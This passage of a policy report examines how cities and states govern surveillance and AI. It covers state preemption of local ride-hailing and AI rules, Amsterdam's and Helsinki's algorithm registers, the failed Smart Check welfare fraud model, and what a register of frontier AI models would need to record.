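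Strong advocates mattered too. In the pooled results, each additional 1 percent of the population under local rules reduced the odds of a state law by over 3 percent where health groups were weak and raised the odds by just over 2 percent where those groups were strongest. This finding is less secure, because when Shipan and Volden examined the three kinds of law separately, it was statistically significant only for laws on cigarette packs.

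These are statistical associations, and something unmeasured, such as changing public opinion, could have influenced both cities and states. The study also counts any restaurant smoking restriction as an adoption, from a required nonsmoking section to a total ban. Even if city laws made a state law more likely, the study doesn't show that the state law was as strong.

### Which pattern fits facial recognition?

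Massachusetts looks most like a snowball. Its legislature is full-time, and when it acted, roughly a sixth of the state's population lived in places with local bans or moratoriums. The ACLU of Massachusetts was campaigning for both local and state limits, so advocates who had won in Somerville and Boston kept pushing for state limits.

Maine fits the smoking study less well. Its legislature is part-time, so the study would predict a pressure valve, in which city laws make a state law less likely. But Portland, Maine's largest city, banned facial recognition in 2020, and the state passed one of the strictest laws in the country a year later. A footnote by Shipan and Volden may explain this. They suggest that where cities have only limited jurisdiction, advocates may treat a local law as a partial victory and keep campaigning. A city ban on police use doesn't cover the state police or the motor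 vehicle bureau, which holds a photograph of nearly every adult.

California is a difficult case for the view that city laws make a state law more likely, especially since its legislature is one of the most professional in the country. San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley all passed bans on facial recognition in 2019. The state responded with a three-year ban on its use in police body cameras, which lapsed at the start of 2023. The three cities held less than 4 percent of California's population, so their influence on the state may have been small from the start. Police bans also lack one of the pressures behind smoking laws. Restaurant owners who fear losing smokers to the next town have a reason to want a statewide rule, but police departments don't compete for customers, so a local ban gives them no such reason.

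The evidence that city laws *caused* state laws is thin. It is mostly that the city laws came first, and the timing does not always support the claim. Massachusetts state senator Cynthia Creem filed a bill for a statewide moratorium in January 2019, before any US city had passed a ban. Virginia's law followed reports that Norfolk detectives had used Clearview AI's face-search app, which suggests that a local scandal prompted the law, rather than a local ordinance. Four of the five state laws also came after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, when legislators across the country were looking for ways to restrain the police.

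To establish causation, a researcher would want hearing testimony or drafting records showing that legislators relied on a city's experience. Some evidence of this kind exists for smoking laws. Researchers quoted by Shipan and Volden found that New York policymakers were reassured that restaurants had not collapsed in places with local rules. For facial recognition, city bans probably gave advocates in Massachusetts and Maine a working example and made a state law somewhat more likely, but they did not determine how strong it would be.

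### Approving a product that keeps changing

Approval before purchase suits a license plate reader. The device does one main thing, and a council can ask where the police will put it, how long they will keep the images, and who can search them. The answers will probably still be true a year later.

A general-purpose AI model is harder to describe in a use policy. The same chatbot can draft a press release, summarize a police report, or rank applicants for housing, and an employee can switch between these tasks without buying anything. San Francisco's rule would require new approval for a new purpose if the chatbot counted as surveillance technology, which it might if it stored residents' conversations. But someone would have to notice the new use first. Employees may also use tools the city never bought. Harvard's Belfer Center has pointed out this gap in surveillance laws.

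Updates cause a second problem. A vendor can replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name, so the system in use in December may be much more capable than the one the council approved in March. San Francisco's requirement to name the manufacturer and model number might not reveal this change, because it was written for equipment that stays the same until somebody replaces it. The city could require new approval for every significant update, but it took about three years to approve 53 policies, and AI vendors can update their models several times a year.

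San Francisco's ban on facial recognition now allows a department to buy a product that can recognize faces, provided that nobody uses that function. The exception is practical because manufacturers build the feature into ordinary devices, but it makes the ban depend on what employees do after the purchase. A council overseeing an AI model with hundreds of possible uses would depend even more on logs and audits, which San Francisco has already found difficult for drones and cameras.

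Cities would probably do better to approve uses instead of products, as San Jose's risk tiers partly do. A council could let staff use any model to draft emails but require a vote before any model helps decide who gets a permit. These rules would still apply after a model was updated, although the council would need someone to test whether the new version did the approved task as well as the old one. They would cover only the city's own use. A developer that lost the contract could keep training the same model, and residents could keep using it at home.

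## State override of city rules, from ride-hailing to facial recognition

A city takes a bigger risk when it regulates a private company than when it bans its own police from using facial recognition, because the company can ask the state to take away the city's power to regulate it. The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft did this across most of the United States in about four years.

### Austin's fingerprint rule

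Austin required taxi drivers to pass a fingerprint-based criminal background check. On 17 December 2015 its council extended the requirement to ride-hailing drivers, who had until 1 February 2017 to comply. Ride-hailing companies called fingerprinting burdensome and unnecessary, since they already ran checks on drivers' names. The broadcaster WTSP reported that city officials wanted the extra layer of security.

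Uber also had a commercial reason to object. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017) cites an analysis of Uber's data in which nearly half of its drivers stopped driving for the company within a year. Uber therefore needed a constant supply of new drivers, and it fought hardest against rules that slowed recruitment or made drivers employees.

A campaign group funded by Uber and Lyft gathered 65,000 signatures in three weeks for a weaker ordinance. The city certified more than 25,000 of them, and its code then required the council to adopt the companies' text or call an election. The council called the election, which the city clerk thought could cost more than $500,000, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that no major US city had put such rules to a vote before.

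On 7 May 2016 voters rejected the companies' ordinance, Proposition 1, by 48,673 votes to 38,539, or 55.8 percent to 44.2 percent (Community Impact, 2016). Turnout was about 17 percent, according to KUT News' *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). Campaign filings showed that the companies had spent more than $8 million and their opponents just over $100,000, while AP's *Austin voters keep fingerprinting for Uber, Lyft drivers* put the companies' spending at $9 million. Even at the lower figure, the companies spent over $200 for each vote they won.

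Uber and Lyft stopped service in Austin on 9 May. Smaller companies that accepted fingerprinting, including a nonprofit called RideAustin, soon took over much of the business. This is evidence against the claim that ride-hailing couldn't work under the rule, although these companies never had to compete with Uber while following it.

The state then granted the two companies what Austin's voters had refused them. House Bill 100, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 29 May 2017, gave the state sole authority over ride-hailing, with exceptions for places such as airports. It required background checks but not fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin immediately, a little over a year after the referendum.

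### How Uber and Lyft won in the states

Texas acted later than most states. In August 2017, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute counted 33 states that explicitly preempted local ride-hailing rules and seven more that did so partially, according to Mobility Lab, a transportation research group. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) counted 41 states that had removed some or all local power over ride-hailing. Gali Racabi, a labor law scholar at Cornell, later counted 42.

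These totals combine very different laws. According to the state-by-state table in the Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy*, Colorado puts ride-hailing companies entirely under state control, while a 2017 California law only stops cities from requiring a driver to hold several business licenses. Illinois set minimum standards, which cities could exceed.

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, argue that Uber succeeded by first ignoring the taxi rules, instead of trying to repeal them, and building a large following. Governments then wrote separate rules for Uber and left taxis under the old ones. The authors call this "challenger capture" because Uber largely got its way. Customers and drivers were too scattered to organize, so they depended on better-organized interests, and often on Uber itself, to speak for them.

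Moving to the statehouse helped Uber because cities had traditionally regulated taxis. In a city, Uber faced officials who managed the streets and taxi owners who knew the council. Those opponents usually had less influence over state legislators, many of whom had never dealt with taxi regulation. Uber could afford to lobby almost everywhere. In a labor-side advocacy report, Borkholder and colleagues counted 370 active Uber lobbyists in 44 states in 2016 and found that Uber had written or co-written the original bills in Oregon and Ohio.

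The best evidence for this explanation comes from Rosebrook's *Who Governs What?* (2019), which examines state and local ride-hailing rules through 2018. States overrode cities when the companies lobbied them, particularly in the year after a city had restricted ride-hailing. They did not respond when the services arrived or adopt statewide versions of popular city policies. This pattern is almost the reverse of the snowball effect in the smoking study, where a city's law could encourage the state to adopt the same protection.

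Rosebrook's finding is still an association. A city crackdown also makes the news and annoys riders, and legislators may have been responding to riders as much as to lobbyists. The companies didn't always win. An Oregon bill to override Portland's rules failed after the public learned that Uber had used software to identify public officials and stop them from hailing rides.

Moving a dispute to a higher level of government can also hurt a company. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, compares the United States with Germany, where the taxi industry's association quickly made the dispute national. It took the fight to courts and administrative agencies, where Uber's disregard for the law mattered far more than its popularity with customers. Germany all but shut the company down. Moving a dispute up therefore favors whichever side is better organized at the higher level, which in American statehouses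 was usually Uber.

### New York City kept its powers

Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on ride-hailing vehicles in 2015. Uber responded with television advertisements and a "de Blasio" option in its app that showed passengers a 25-minute wait, and he dropped the plan. But in August 2018, the City Council passed a one-year pause on new licenses for most for-hire vehicles, exempting wheelchair-accessible ones. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission later continued the limits.

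The council also told the commission to set a minimum for drivers' pay. The rule took effect in February 2019 and initially set the minimum for an ordinary trip, in dollars, at

(0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilization rate.

The utilization rate is the share of drivers' working time that they spend with a passenger in the car. The commission started with an industry-wide rate of 58 percent, so companies had to pay drivers at least $23 for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes. The goal was about $17 an hour after expenses. Because the formula divided by the utilization rate, more waiting time would raise the required pay for each trip, which also gave the companies a reason not to fill the streets with empty cars. Uber and Lyft later responded in part by locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low.

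New York City could do all this because the state's ride-hailing law exempted it, as Racabi notes. It also helped that the commission already licensed the cars and drivers of car services, and that Uber had joined this system when it entered the city. Uber's New York drivers gave their fingerprints, although the same requirement had made the company leave Austin.

The size of the market probably mattered too. Collier and colleagues describe New York as especially lucrative for Uber, and many drivers there depended on ride-hailing for most of their income. Drivers' protests achieved modest success in New York and almost none elsewhere. New York City also has more than two-fifths of its state's population and a similar share of the seats in the legislature, while Austin has about 3 percent of Texas's population. A company that wants the state to override city rules therefore has a much poorer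 chance in New York than in Texas.

### The case for a single state rule

A ride-hailing trip often crosses a city line, and a driver in a large metropolitan area may pass through a dozen municipalities in a day. If each one required its own license, fee and background check, many part-time drivers would give up. Uber could pay lawyers to track the differences, but a small rival might not be able to afford that, so a patchwork of local rules could protect the largest company.

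Local rules also affect people who have no vote on them. Suburban commuters lost Uber and Lyft in Austin just as residents did, but they couldn't vote on Proposition 1. The state legislature answers to both groups. Thelen also cites a finding that most state ride-hailing bills won more than 70 percent support from both parties, so state override was not simply a partisan tactic.

Industries can also capture city governments. The Mississippi Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank, argues that taxi companies used local government to keep out competitors at customers' expense. A 2016 Mississippi law overrode a new licensing ordinance in Jackson and let ride-hailing services operate in cities that had disallowed them. In such cities, keeping the local rules would have mainly benefited taxi owners.

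These are good reasons to have one rule, but they don't show that it has to be weak. Texas could have required a single fingerprint check valid in every city. The state also left taxis under local regulation, which critics of the law called special treatment for Uber and Lyft, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. It's hard to see why a patchwork of city rules is acceptable for taxis but intolerable for ride-hailing. The compliance argument is stronger for software that is the same in every city, because a developer might have to build a separate version to satisfy one council.

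### Robotaxis in San Francisco

California's cities never had much power over robotaxis, because two state agencies regulate them. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may put driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The commission had already taken charge of regulating ride-hailing in 2013.

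On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's transportation officials had objected, and so had its fire department, which had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. San Francisco's firefighters saw the problem firsthand, but the city had no authority to stop it and could only present its evidence to the commission.

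On 2 October a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. State oversight eventually worked, but only after someone had been seriously hurt. In 2024 a state senator proposed giving larger cities some control over robotaxis, but the bill failed, so San Francisco still depended on agencies it does not run.

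### Texas's broad override law

House Bill 100 dealt with one industry, but in 2023 Texas passed a much broader law, House Bill 2127, the Texas Regulatory Consistency Act. Unless another statute expressly allows it, a city may not regulate conduct in a field already occupied by certain state codes, including those on business, labor and property. The law also lets people and trade associations sue a city over an ordinance that injures them. Supporters extended the argument for uniform rules to businesses in general. Opponents pointed to local rules in Austin and Dallas that guaranteed construction workers rest breaks.

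The main practical problem is that the word "field" is vague, so a city has to guess how much of a subject a court will consider occupied by state law. A small city may abandon an ordinance rather than pay for a court case to find out.

Houston sued the state in July 2023, and San Antonio and El Paso joined. They argued that the Texas constitution lets larger cities govern themselves unless the legislature clearly limits that power, and that this law was too vague to do so. On 30 August a district judge in Austin declared the whole act unconstitutional, but the state appealed and the law took effect on 1 September. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the cities' case without deciding whether the act was constitutional. It found that the cities had not shown an injury traceable to the state, which leaves most enforcement to private parties. Under its reasoning, later challenges would more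 likely arise from disputes over particular ordinances, in which a city would be defending itself against a business.

### Whether state facial recognition laws void city bans

Like the Massachusetts law, the facial recognition laws of Washington, Vermont and Maine left stricter city rules in place. None of the four states requires its police to use the technology, so a department that never uses it can obey both the city and the state. A claim of conflict preemption would therefore be weak even where a state statute doesn't mention local law.

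Virginia comes closest to writing a minimum standard into law. Under its 2022 law, local police who use facial recognition must adopt the state police's model policy or write one that meets or exceeds its standards. But Virginia follows Dillon's rule, so a city council would need a state grant of power to ban the technology completely. Declining to pay for the software would be legally safer.

Police chiefs also had less reason than Uber to seek a state override. A chief who dislikes a city ban can try to persuade the council that passed it, or ask the state police to run a search if the ban allows that. The software's vendors lose a customer when a city bans police use, but they can still sell to other local buyers, while a ride-hailing rule can close the local market to a company like Uber.

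### Texas's AI act and a city's own use of AI

Texas has gone much further with a general AI law. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, overrides any local ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". It defines such a system broadly, as a machine-based one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which easily covers facial recognition.

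An ordinance regulating how private companies in Austin use AI would almost certainly be void. It is less clear whether a city may still make rules for its own staff. The clause has no exception for such rules. It explicitly includes resolutions, which councils often use to instruct city managers, and the act requires courts to interpret it broadly.

Pflugerville's SAFE Act is therefore vulnerable. Its ban on social scoring largely repeats a state ban, but it also requires a council vote before the city uses facial recognition, which goes beyond House Bill 149. The state act limits government use of biometric identification only where gathering the data without consent would violate a person's legal rights. A vendor that lost a sale could argue that the vote requirement is the kind of local regulation the legislature meant to remove.

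Pflugerville could reasonably reply that Texas courts expect the legislature to speak with unmistakable clarity before it takes power from a home rule city, and that a city has to give its employees some instructions about the tools they use. It could also point to Senate Bill 1964, another 2025 Texas law, which directs local governments to adopt a state code of ethics for AI. It would be strange if one law required cities to have AI policies and another voided them. These arguments are stronger for ordinary staff policies than for a ban that is stricter than state law.

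It is also unclear who could bring the challenge. Only the attorney general can enforce House Bill 149, apart from some sanctions by licensing agencies, and the act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. But the legislature placed the act in the Business and Commerce Code, one of the codes that House Bill 2127 protects from local regulation. A company might therefore sue under House Bill 2127, and the city would answer that it was managing its own operations, not regulating anyone's conduct.

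A Texas city could still decide case by case what to buy, whatever a court decided about ordinances. House Bill 149 doesn't require it to buy a chatbot or renew a camera contract. It can refuse a product it considers unsafe and negotiate how a vendor stores its data, because a contract is an agreement, not a local regulation. Pflugerville's restriction on training AI models with city data would be safer as a clause in each contract than in an ordinance. But the next council or city manager can agree to different terms without the public notice and vote that a surveillance ordinance requires.

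The state act also requires the city to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious. If the attorney general finds a violation, the city has 60 days to fix it before the state can sue. Penalties start at $10,000 for a violation that can be fixed and reach $200,000 for one that cannot. Residents can complain to the attorney general through a website, but the act gives their city council no role in enforcing it.

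## Public algorithm registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and national government

Amsterdam and Helsinki have gone further than the notice Texas requires by publishing algorithm registers. In these public lists, officials describe the algorithms their government uses, including each one's purpose, data and safeguards. Unlike a surveillance ordinance, a register doesn't give anyone a vote on whether officials may adopt a tool.

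### From two cities to a national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki appear to have launched their registers on 28 September 2020, although sources disagree. The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* reproduces a post by Amsterdam's deputy mayor that gives this date. The joint launch statement, City of Helsinki's *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world to launch open*, announced that both registers opened on the same day at a technology summit. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a Dutch government website, instead gives 2019.

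*Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reported that Helsinki's first entries were chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Amsterdam first listed its parking enforcement system, a program that sorted residents' complaints, and another that helped decide which reports to investigate first. *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), the paper that set out the idea, said the cities had more than thirty AI projects between them but listed only those that had at least reached a pilot.

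A national scandal made algorithm registers urgent in the Netherlands. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and in 2021 the government resigned. The national government opened its own Algorithm Register in 2022, partly because of a parliamentary motion, according to a letter from the state secretary for the interior (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

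Amsterdam merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025, which saved it the cost of running its own. It is less clear how well Helsinki has kept its register up to date.

The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) for 5 June 2026 showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 participating organizations. Descriptions had increased by 40 percent since the previous July. Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined but published nothing. The interior ministry wants 1,600 descriptions by the end of 2026. At the pace of the first months of the year, about 25 a month, the register would just reach that number.

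### What one entry contains

Amsterdam's parking enforcement has been on the register since the beginning. The city's camera cars read the license plates of parked vehicles. The Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement* entry, last changed on 13 July 2026, contains the following:

| Field | What Amsterdam published |
| --- | --- |
| Category and status | "Impactful"; in use since July 2022 |
| Impact assessments | A quick privacy scan, a full data protection impact assessment, and an "ethical guide", the city's own information sheet on the ethics of a tool |
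| Goal and impact | The cars monitor more than 190,000 parking spaces for drivers who have neither paid nor hold a permit |
| Considerations | Empty |
| Human intervention | An inspector checks that the software read the plate correctly and looks at the photographs for special circumstances, such as unloading; in doubtful cases an inspector goes to the spot |
| Risk management | Low risk; the main danger is that both the software and the inspector misread a plate; drivers can view the photographs online and have six weeks to object |
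| Data | Images of plates, with place and time; the city anonymizes them after 48 hours if the driver paid, and otherwise keeps them as long as objections and appeals require |
| Technical design | Software finds the plate, adjusts the image, reads the characters and blurs bystanders; a national parking database then checks whether the car may park there |

The entry would be useful to a driver fined by mistake, who learns that a person should have looked at the photograph, where she can see it herself, and how long she has to object. The technical section ends by disclosing that the cars also collect data on parking demand and types of permit holder.

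The entry is much less useful for judging the system. It gives no error rate, no count of fines that the city later withdrew, and no name for the software's supplier. The field for weighing the benefits of scanning against its drawbacks is empty. Haataja and colleagues wanted every entry to explain such tradeoffs and how the government measures a system's performance.

The missing error rate matters because readers need it to judge the claim of low risk. The Dutch data protection authority used municipal figures to estimate that scan cars cause around 500,000 unjustified fines a year nationwide, according to NL Times' *Camera scanning cars issue 500,000 unjustified parking fines per year, regulator says*. That estimate doesn't give Amsterdam's share, and a wrong parking fine does far less harm than a wrong accusation of benefit fraud. Still, readers of the entry can't tell whether Amsterdam's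 cars do better than average.

### Who has to register

No Dutch law requires a public body to register its algorithms. In *Netherlands*, a survey of the law on automated government decisions, Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) describe registration as voluntary for now and expect it to become mandatory.

The register has three categories. "High-risk" systems are those the EU's AI Act classifies as such, and "impactful" ones directly affect citizens or businesses, as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025) explains. Everything else is "other". In June 2026 the register had 41 high-risk entries, 653 impactful ones and 757 others, so just over half described tools that their owners considered minor.

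Dutch ministers have relied on promises to fill the national algorithm register. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025) repeats a 2023 pledge to register at least the high-risk algorithms by 2025. In June 2025, the climate minister told parliament that the organizations under her ministry had no entries, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025).

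The *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands July 2023*, from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), proposed a risk-based duty to register algorithms, with a deadline for high-risk ones. Around mid-2025, when the register had reached 1,000 entries, the AP called for mandatory registration by all government organizations. Its figures, reported by the Dutch privacy site PONT Data&Privacy, show why: more than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing, and only 5 percent of the algorithms in the register had undergone a fundamental rights assessment.

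Officials who studied a legal duty to register algorithms in 2025 opposed it. They expected a law to slow registration down, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive supervisor. They recommended "obligatory self-regulation" instead, which makes the expectation of a later legal duty look optimistic. Limiting the duty to high-risk and impactful tools would answer part of the cost objection, since it would exclude the 757 minor ones. It would still need a supervisor, because public bodies could file poor entries.

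Nobody knows how many algorithms are missing from the register. The best indication comes from a 2024 study by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which Verboeket and van den Brink summarize. The authorities it investigated reported 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in use, and many of the 433 were not in the register. Most had no impact assessment, including a third of the high-risk systems.

Britain requires part of its government to register algorithmic tools. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a shared form for describing them. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Local councils can use the form but don't have to, so British cities are about as free as Dutch ones not to disclose the tools they use.

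The EU's AI Act creates a European database of high-risk AI systems. The companies that supply these systems are mainly responsible for registering them, and must do so before selling them or putting them into use. The Dutch authority points out that the database leaves out simple decision rules that contain no AI, even when officials use them to grant or recover benefits. The database will also be of little use for some time, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for others.

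### Smart Check, a fairer way to look for welfare fraud

Amsterdam's most instructive algorithm is Smart Check, a model the city has since abandoned. The city began designing it in 2019 to screen every new welfare application and flag those that deserved investigation. Caseworkers already did this by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so an unwarranted investigation is unpleasant for the applicant even if the city pays in the end. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

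The city designed its model carefully. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a model whose predictions people can trace back to their causes. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. It combined these facts into a risk score, and anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. This data was a weak point from the start, because investigators had found more than half of those cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of recipients.

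The city then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
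| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure, because flags against them were more often wrong. It disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the other three. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Tuning could not have equalized every measure. The third figure is the first multiplied by the second (for Dutch applicants, 34.58 percent of 39.60 percent is 13.7 percent). The fourth is the third divided by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. That share was about 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch ones, as judged by human investigators, who may have been biased. As long as this share differs between groups, a model that makes any mistakes can't have equal figures on the first, second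 and fourth measures at once.

Before putting the model to use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff investigate the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 percent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they had roughly the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

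The data scientists tried to fix the model by reweighting its training data. They gave more weight to past applicants who were Western nationals and had deserved investigation, or who were non-Western nationals and had not, and less weight to the rest. On the test data, this removed most of the gap between nationalities. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the team had not been trying to fix.

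The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, objected even to a fairer model. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still asked officials in March 2022 to abandon the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

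The city went ahead with a live pilot in the summer of 2023, and the model was biased again despite the repair. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22 percent more often than men. It mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was mounting by then, so the test results may not have been the only reason.

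The cause of the new bias is still uncertain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff score was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias reversed. Its analysis also has limits. Privacy law meant the city had to run the tests and hand over totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

Smart Check is good evidence that a capable city can find out what is wrong with a system before relying on it. Amsterdam had data scientists, several years, a human process to compare the model with, and a project manager who was willing to see the project fail. A city that judged the project only on paper would have seen three expert approvals and a successful bias test. Only testing on real applications showed that the model was no improvement, and that testing put some applicants through needless investigations. It couldn't resolve the Participation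 Council's objection, because even an unbiased model might be too intrusive for a 3 percent problem.

The national government has since worked on general advice. *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, presents a practical guide that technical experts, lawyers and ethicists prepared. In it, TNO scientist Cor Veenman warns that even an unbiased algorithm fails if it delivers no results. Smart Check was biased and also failed to deliver results.

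### Does the register show what matters?

The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page includes software that locates lampposts, models groundwater and makes old handwriting searchable. A skeptic could conclude from such entries that cities register harmless tools and don't disclose the contested ones.

The second half of the charge is only partly true of Amsterdam. The same page lists Smart Check and two models that looked for illegal holiday rentals and illegal subletting, all marked as out of use. It also lists face-comparison software that is still in use. But in September 2025 the impact assessment field was empty for that software and for an image recognition tool for collecting advertising tax, although the city had labeled both as impactful. The assessments may have been done, but residents can't read them there.

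Smart Check's own entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, is a better example of how an entry can mislead. According to it, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. Amsterdam last edited this text in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot contradicted it. The entry is marked "out of use" but gives no results or reason for stopping, so a reader would think the city had dropped a promising tool.

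Other municipalities do worse. Almere writes in its entry for its scan cars that the algorithms "remain vested in the suppliers", so residents learn only that the city doesn't hold them.

The same Algorithm Register entry lists the suppliers' ISO certification as a safeguard. Another entry, for a decision tree used with welfare applications, has an empty data field. The only risk it lists is that someone might wrongly decide not to apply, which is a serious risk for a person entitled to welfare.

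A footnote in a government letter to the Tweede Kamer allows public bodies to keep algorithms that select people for checks out of the register, or to publish only part of their descriptions, if fraudsters could use the details to adapt their behavior. The bodies must be able to justify these exceptions. This is a good reason to withhold individual risk indicators, but algorithms that select people for checks are also the most likely to repeat the benefits scandal. A public body could still disclose that such an algorithm exists, who is responsible for it and how often it is wrong.

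Defenders reply that a register gives journalists and auditors a starting point. Haataja and colleagues had both groups in mind as users, along with scientists, politicians and activists, and never claimed that a register alone would prevent harm. An entry provides a name, a contact address and a list of assessments, which is most of what someone needs to make a precise records request.

There is little evidence on who reads registers. Smart Check received the closest scrutiny of any Amsterdam algorithm, and that scrutiny did not depend on a register. Lighthouse Reports requested records on it from the city in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. The newsroom had already spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere. Amsterdam's willingness to hand over code and run outside tests did more for the public than its register entry. The interior ministry has at least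 asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organizations fill in the register form.

### What a register could record about a general chatbot

A general-purpose model is as hard to describe in a register as in a use policy, but Amsterdam has tried to do so for ChatAmsterdam, an assistant for city employees. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the city gets through Microsoft's cloud. According to the Algorithm Register's *ChatAmsterdam* entry, the city uses the model without further training. Two filters screen for dangerous or sensitive prompts, and staff review the stored prompts by hand.

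The entry describes the safeguards reasonably well but contains almost nothing about what employees do with the assistant. It was last changed in September 2025 and still describes a trial for a limited period, although the city had by then opened ChatAmsterdam to all its officials, as it announced in May (Municipality of Amsterdam, 2025). The entry also omits the findings of the city's analysis of an earlier chatbot pilot, in which outdated information and missing context led to wrong answers and some answers showed social bias (Municipality of Amsterdam, 2024).

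The categories also fit badly. ChatAmsterdam counts as "other", presumably because it doesn't deal with residents, while Einstein, a much simpler chatbot for visitors to the city's website, counts as "impactful". Yet an official could use ChatAmsterdam to summarize a resident's file or draft a refusal. According to the Algorithm Register, the city avoids generative AI in a chatbot that does serve residents, and people write and check every answer in advance.

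A better entry would list the tasks for which employees may use the model and the tasks for which they have used it. The city could work out the second list from the prompts it already stores. The entry would also give the exact version of the model, the date of each update, and the results of tests on the main tasks. The vendor has to supply some of this, and one way to get it is the AI FactSheet, a standard form for American public buyers. Even a complete entry would cover only Amsterdam's use of GPT-4o, not how OpenAI trained the model or what its staff did with it before release.

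### What a register of frontier models would need

A register that reached those earlier stages would have to start with the training run. An entry would need to exist before the run began, and the developer would have to keep adding to it:

- the developer, the planned amount of computation, the data centers and the expected dates;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, with the date and the version of the model for each;
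- what the developer's own staff and systems use the model for before release;
- how the developer protects the model's parameters from theft;
- serious incidents, and the name of the person who can stop the run.

Smart Check's outdated entry shows why the dates matter. A test result describes one version of a system under one set of conditions, and a model can change a great deal during training. An entry written at the start of training and never updated could be worse than no entry, because it would reassure people about a model that has since changed.

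Developers would also have a stronger case for secrecy than a welfare office, because details of their security measures could help thieves and their training plans are valuable to competitors. A workable register would probably need a confidential part for inspectors and a public summary. California already has the confidential part for the risks of internal use, but not much of a public summary.

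A register of frontier AI would differ mainly in who writes the entries. Amsterdam's results are patchy even though the city can order its own departments to describe their tools, and it has no power to make OpenAI describe a training run. New York State can come closer through the disclosure statements it requires. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but a list of names doesn't show how developers trained and tested them.

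Amsterdam could still improve its register entry for ChatAmsterdam at almost no cost by linking it to the developer's published safety report for the exact model in use, and noting when the report and the model no longer match. Residents and council members would then at least know which tests the developer claims to have done on the system their officials use every day.

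## Joint purchasing and standard contract clauses for government AI

A city cannot order its algorithm vendors to complete a register entry, but it can require the information as a condition of purchase. San Jose, California, tried this and found that a city asking alone had little success.

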